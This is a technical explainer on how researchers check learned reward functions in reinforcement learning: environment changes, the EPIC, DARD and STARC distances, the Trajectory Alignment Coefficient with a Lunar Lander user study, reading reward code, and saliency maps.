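### Choosing what to change

Some changes to the environment reveal much more than others. Locking the middle drawer would show how the reward ranks the upper drawer. Painting the cabinet would not show this, though it might expose a reward that depends on colour.

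Adding a little randomness to the environment can be enough to reveal a difference between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues compared two hand-written rewards in a grid of nine cells. If the agent always moves where it intends, both rewards have the same best policy, which goes along the middle row, so a viewer could not tell the rewards apart from videos of that policy. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policies differ. One of the rewards has a cliff beside the middle row with a penalty of 4, so the agent does better to take the top row at a penalty of 1. Counting only those two penalties, the top row is better once the risk of falling exceeds one in four.

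Sapora and colleagues tried this kind of change on their simulated robots by replacing 5% of actions with random ones. In a harder test, they made ten variants of each robot with different limb lengths and joint ranges. Policies that had only copied the expert's actions did much worse with the altered bodies. New policies trained on the improved rewards did better, and adding the learned shaping helped further.

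There is also some theory about which environments are worth trying. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards learned from expert demonstrations. Demonstrations in a single environment, however many, leave parts of the reward undetermined, including the rewards for situations the expert cannot reach. Earlier research had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this. The paper's method first goes through all the available environments in turn, then repeatedly requests demonstrations in whichever one should add the most information. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

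Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it doesn't cover comparisons between clips. But a tester can borrow the idea by listing a few rewards that would all explain the original video, such as "open the middle drawer" and "open whichever drawer is easiest", and then looking for a change to the environment that would make policies trained on them behave differently. If the tester stiffens the middle drawer, a policy trained on the first reward will pull harder, and one trained on the second will go to another drawer.

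This only works for explanations that someone has thought of. Villin and colleagues' main guarantee likewise covers a fixed list of environments. For an environment outside the list, part of the possible error remains no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives. A researcher who has tried a locked drawer, a stiff drawer and a new starting position will know more about the reward than they could learn from any number of votes on the original video, but they still won't know how it scores closing a drawer on someone's fingers.

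## Checking the reward function itself

A researcher can compute how a reward function scores closing a drawer on someone's fingers without having a robot arm do it, because the function returns a number for any state and action. The score is hard to interpret on its own, since potential shaping can make the score for a single step large or small without affecting what the agent learns to do. Every check therefore compares the reward with something else: a true reward, a person's ranking of trajectories, or the researcher's own idea of what the reward should depend on.

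### Distance from a true reward

Benchmarks come with a true reward, so there the comparison can be direct. Gleave and colleagues proposed the *EPIC distance* (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which takes two steps. The first step removes potential shaping from each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The formula starts with the reward for the move, adds the average reward for moves that leave the new state, and subtracts both the average for moves that leave the old state and the overall average. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks the first and last of these averages slightly. The averages cancel the amounts that shaping adds when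 the agent enters a state and subtracts when it leaves.

The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two processed rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change its distance from another.

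A drawer that is either closed or open gives a small example. One reward pays 1 each time the drawer opens. A second is the same reward with shaping added ($\Phi$ is 5 when the drawer is open and 0 when it is closed). A third pays 1 for each step on which the drawer stays open. With $\gamma = 1$ and all four moves equally likely, the rewards look like this:

| Move | Pays for opening | Same, with shaping | Both after processing | Pays for staying open | After processing |
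|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to closed | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Closed to open | 1 | 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Open to closed | 0 | −5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Open to open | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

The first two rewards become identical, so their distance is 0. The third has a correlation of −0.45 with them, which gives a distance of 0.85. That large distance is right because an arm that earns 1 for each opening does best by opening and closing the drawer forever. A clip that stopped at the first opening would look the same under all three rewards.

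EPIC also distinguishes the two grid rewards whose best paths differ only when the floor is slippery. Their distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Two other rewards for the same grid have a distance of 0 because they differ only in scale and shaping, although they look very different cell by cell.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most

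$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is at least 1, and it grows if the tested transitions under-represent the ones that the best policies make. The guarantee is a loose one. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The formula allows a loss of at least 1,600 times the distance, which rules nothing out unless the distance is below 0.125.

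### Choosing the transitions

An EPIC distance depends on which transitions the researcher tests. Gleave and colleagues built the "Mirage" reward, with its false goal on the far side of the maze wall, to demonstrate this. They measured its distance from the true reward, and those of several learned rewards, on transitions from a policy that moves at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two:

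| Reward | Random movement | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The reward learned from comparisons trained good policies and Mirage did not, yet on random movement Mirage looks four times closer to the true reward. On the expert's transitions, which are the closest equivalent to a video of a well-trained policy, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward. The mixture reveals Mirage's error because the expert's actions often take the point around the wall and the random actions make it stray from the path to the goal.

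The other distances change much less, and the learned rewards keep the same order in every column. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions, but a false goal that neither policy ever approaches would still go unnoticed. Transitions from the policies in a retraining test are also useful, because training pushes those policies toward whatever the learned reward overrates. Using them means giving up EPIC's main convenience, its speed. A rough set of distances for the point on a line took 17 seconds, far less than training a single policy.

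### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC's averages cause a different problem for learned rewards. EPIC draws the states before and after a move independently, so many of the moves it scores are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward network trained on real movement was not trained on moves like this, so its scores for them are arbitrary, and those scores affect the EPIC distance.

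To isolate the effect, Wulfe and colleagues used a task in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They built a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible move and returned random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on the noisy reward did as well as policies trained on the shaped reward, but the noisy reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64.

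Their correction, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* or DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw states that the agent could actually reach:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state reachable in one step from $s$, and $S''$ is a state reachable in one step from $s'$. The last term can still pair states that no single action connects, but those states are at least close together. DARD gave the noisy reward a distance of 0.

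DARD also did better than EPIC on learned rewards. In a version of the Reacher task, policies trained on a reward fitted directly to true values had an average return of 82.3, while those trained on a reward learned from comparisons had 32.8. On transitions from random movement, EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one. However, a gap that small doesn't show that policies trained on one reward get less than half the average return of those trained on the other, so DARD is safer for ranking rewards than for deciding whether one is good enough.

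The correction relies on the environment continuing to work as it does now. Gleave and colleagues deliberately scored impossible moves because a changed environment might make them possible. For a robot arm, DARD's tradeoff seems worthwhile, since no change to the cabinet will let the arm teleport. DARD also works poorly where neighbouring steps earn almost the same reward, as in the point maze, because noise in the learned reward then outweighs the real differences.

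Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, who include Gleave, remove one more harmless difference. Suppose that pulling a handle opens the drawer 80% of the time and slips 20% of the time. A reward of 1 for opening and 0 for slipping is worth 0.8 per pull on average, and so is a reward of 0.8 for either outcome. No policy can gain or lose by the switch, but EPIC and DARD may treat the two as different. One STARC metric replaces each reward with

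$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is a state that the action can really lead to and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under some fixed policy, such as random movement. It then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. This is a much stricter test than whether they agree on the best policy. The reward that prefers opening the upper drawer to leaving the drawers alone would fail it even when the middle drawer slides freely, because a policy can still open the upper drawer in that environment.

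Skalse and colleagues also proved that the STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from below as well as above, so a large distance means that some choice between policies would go wrong. EPIC has no such lower bound. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can have one for every environment, since all policies do equally well in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem because it is computed for one particular environment, so a researcher who changes the environment, for example by locking a drawer, has to compute the distance again.

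In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The errors in real learned rewards are less random, so the advantage may not carry over. Estimates in larger environments are also rough. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues measured a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. A reward with a second, false target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the opposite of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, but nobody could tell from 0.90 alone that the shaped reward was perfect.

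*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances like these when the data include true rewards. When they don't, Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators fit a stand-in reward to a very large set of human data and measure distances from that. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. They also suggest learning rewards by several methods and trusting the largest group that agree. This second check is weaker, because rewards learned from the same clips are likely to share any mistakes the clips caused.

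### Agreement with a person's ranking

People who can't write down a true reward can usually still say which of two runs they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the reward function orders the same pairs by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two agree:

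$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the person and the reward, and $Q$ is the number ordered in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result ranges from −1 to 1. If there are ten pairs with no ties, and the two orderings agree on eight and disagree on two, the result is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If one of those eight pairs is instead tied under the reward, the result is 5 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.53.

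Without ties, the coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the Reacher reward that ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly and taught the arm to spin would have scored 0.93. The coefficient is therefore only as good as the trajectories used to compute it. Muslimani and colleagues suggest taking them from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so that their behaviour differs qualitatively. In a small grid task, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, though an agent has few ways to misbehave in a simple grid.

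Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the coefficient to compare learned rewards with true ones on 500 trajectories, all from policies at different stages of training on the *true* reward. The trajectories range from poor to good, but an agent trained on the true reward is unlikely to try the tricks that a flawed reward would rate highly, so the scores may be too favourable.

Both trajectories in a pair should also start from the same state, because shaping lowers each return by the value of $\Phi$ at the start. If two runs have returns of 5 and 4, and $\Phi$ is 2 where the first begins and 0 where the second begins, the shaped returns are 3 and 4. The order reverses even though the shaped reward would train the same policy. Many clips collected for labelling start in different states, so they are unsuitable for this check.

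The coefficient also applies to policies that carry a risk. In an example from the 2025 paper, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks that driver above a parked car, though most people would not. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences in the other five of the six possible comparisons, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 would fix the disagreement, because the parked car would then rank higher.

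### The Lunar Lander study

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the alignment coefficient helps people write rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. One of the researchers had labelled 148 pairs of videos, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs with their labels. Each time participants changed the weights, they all saw the return of each trajectory under their current reward, and six also saw the coefficient.

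Muslimani and colleagues then trained policies on each participant's final reward and measured how often the craft landed on the pad. The average landing rate was 0.63 for participants who had seen the score and 0.20 for those who had not (p = 0.042, one-sided). Participants with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. Both groups could have counted the agreements from the returns, so the study measures the benefit of having that count as a single number.

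The results for individual participants make the averages look less solid:

| Alignment coefficient of the final reward | Saw the score? | Landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

One person accounts for the entire average of the group without the score. Across all 11 rewards, the coefficient and the landing rate correlate at about 0.6. The three rewards with coefficients below 0.5 never produced a landing, but between 0.6 and 0.75 the coefficient did not predict the outcome. Similarly, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that a comparable rank correlation predicted success on a real robot arm only weakly but did identify the worst reward. A low coefficient is therefore a good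 reason to reject a reward before the retraining test, which is the next step for rewards that score high.

Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, and policies trained on these rewards landed 70% of the time. A reward trained this way will score well on its training labels, so checking it requires held-out labels.

### Reading a reward written as code

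The Lunar Lander rewards are weighted sums of eight readable terms, so they also show how much someone can learn by reading a reward function. The sign of each weight is the first thing to check. Three of the five rewards that never led to a landing on the pad contain an obvious mistake. Two give the craft points for moving away from the pad, and one gives it 20 points for crashing.

Signs don't explain everything, as two of the other rewards show:

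| Term | Never landed on the pad | Always landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in distance from the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Increase in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Increase in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg touching the ground | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| Alignment coefficient | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The problem with the first reward is probably its fuel penalty, though most readers would approve of this reward, perhaps more than the second, which slightly encourages speeding up. The penalty is only 0.1, compared with a landing bonus of 10, but it applies on every step. If a careful landing takes 200 steps of main engine, the penalties add up to 20 and the total is −10, the same as for crashing at once. So the second check is to compare the largest total that each term can reach over an episode with the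 value of success. This check would also reveal the problem with the speed term in the invented Reacher reward.

Few people can reliably pick the better reward function by eye. In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a grid world in which an agent can't eat while it is thirsty. With only the code and the expert's ranked videos, the practitioners picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they also had the alignment coefficient, they were right 93% of the time. The rankings came from the task's own measure of success, so they had none of the errors that a person watching video would make.

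A reward function's code still needs checking even if the description of the task is convincing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model to write a reward function from an extremely detailed account of the true reward. The result was often no better aligned than a function written without that account.

### Looking at what a network responds to

A researcher can measure which parts of a neural network's input affect its output, even though the network has no terms to read. A *saliency map* shows, for each pixel or sensor value, how much the reward would change if that value changed slightly. To make an *occlusion map*, the researcher blurs one region of the image at a time and records how the reward changes. This method suits video games better because a ball or a score covers many pixels.

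Michaud and colleagues used such a map to find that their grid reward only checked whether a goal block was visible. The network received two images, from before and after a move. Computing the true reward requires the first image, which shows where the goal was, but the map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second. From this the researchers formed a hypothesis, which they tested on handmade images. With the goal deleted, the network returned nearly 1, as if the agent had succeeded. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it returned nearly 0, and with many goals it returned a large negative number.

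In Breakout, an occlusion map showed that the learned reward sensibly tracked the ball, rather than the score display as in Seaquest. The two differed because Seaquest updates its score on the same step as the reward, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed, while Breakout updates its display one step too late to be useful.

Maps like these show what a reward depends on but not whether the dependence will harm a policy. A harmless change of scale can alter the reward's output enormously, while swapping the scores of the best and second-best states may ruin the behaviour but barely change the map. A map can also understate a fault. In the invented Reacher reward, the arm exploits the speed term, but speed would look unimportant on the map because a small change in it has a hundredth of the effect of an equal change in distance. Handmade inputs are better here because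 a researcher can enter a speed of 300.

### What each check needs

| Check | True reward | Human labels | Depends on video | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yes | No | No | Transitions that cover plausible behaviour |
| DARD | Yes | No | No | The same, and a model of the environment |
| STARC | Yes | No | No | Samples from the environment of interest |
| Alignment coefficient | No | Yes | Usually | Varied trajectories with the same start |
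| Reading code | No | No | No | Terms a person can understand, and their possible range |
| Saliency maps and handmade inputs | No | No | Only if the reward takes images | Someone who knows what ought to matter |

Outside benchmarks, the checks in the first three rows are rarely available. The alignment coefficient is then the only remaining check that compares the reward with people's preferences, and it misses anything the labellers could not see. The Lunar Lander expert, for example, worked from video alone, without any readings.

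Labels made from video can give the worse of two rewards the higher score. Suppose a person labels ten pairs of clips of a gripper. In eight pairs one run is visibly better, and both rewards rank all eight correctly. In the other two pairs, the gripper squeezes the cup with 5 newtons in one run and 50 in the other, but the runs look identical, so the person calls them ties. The first reward ignores force, so it also ties them and gets a perfect 1.0. The second correctly ranks the gentler grip higher, but gets only 8 / √(8 × 10), or 0.89, because the person labeled those pairs as ties.

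One alternative is to ask about quantities instead of clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had language models propose a few measurable features for a task, then generated imaginary trajectories as lists of feature totals. For pandemic rules, a question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. For the gripper, it could compare a cup lifted with 50 newtons and one lifted more slowly with 5 newtons. A program or a language model answered the questions in their experiments, so we don't yet know how well people judge such lists. A person or model also has to propose force as a feature before a question can include it.
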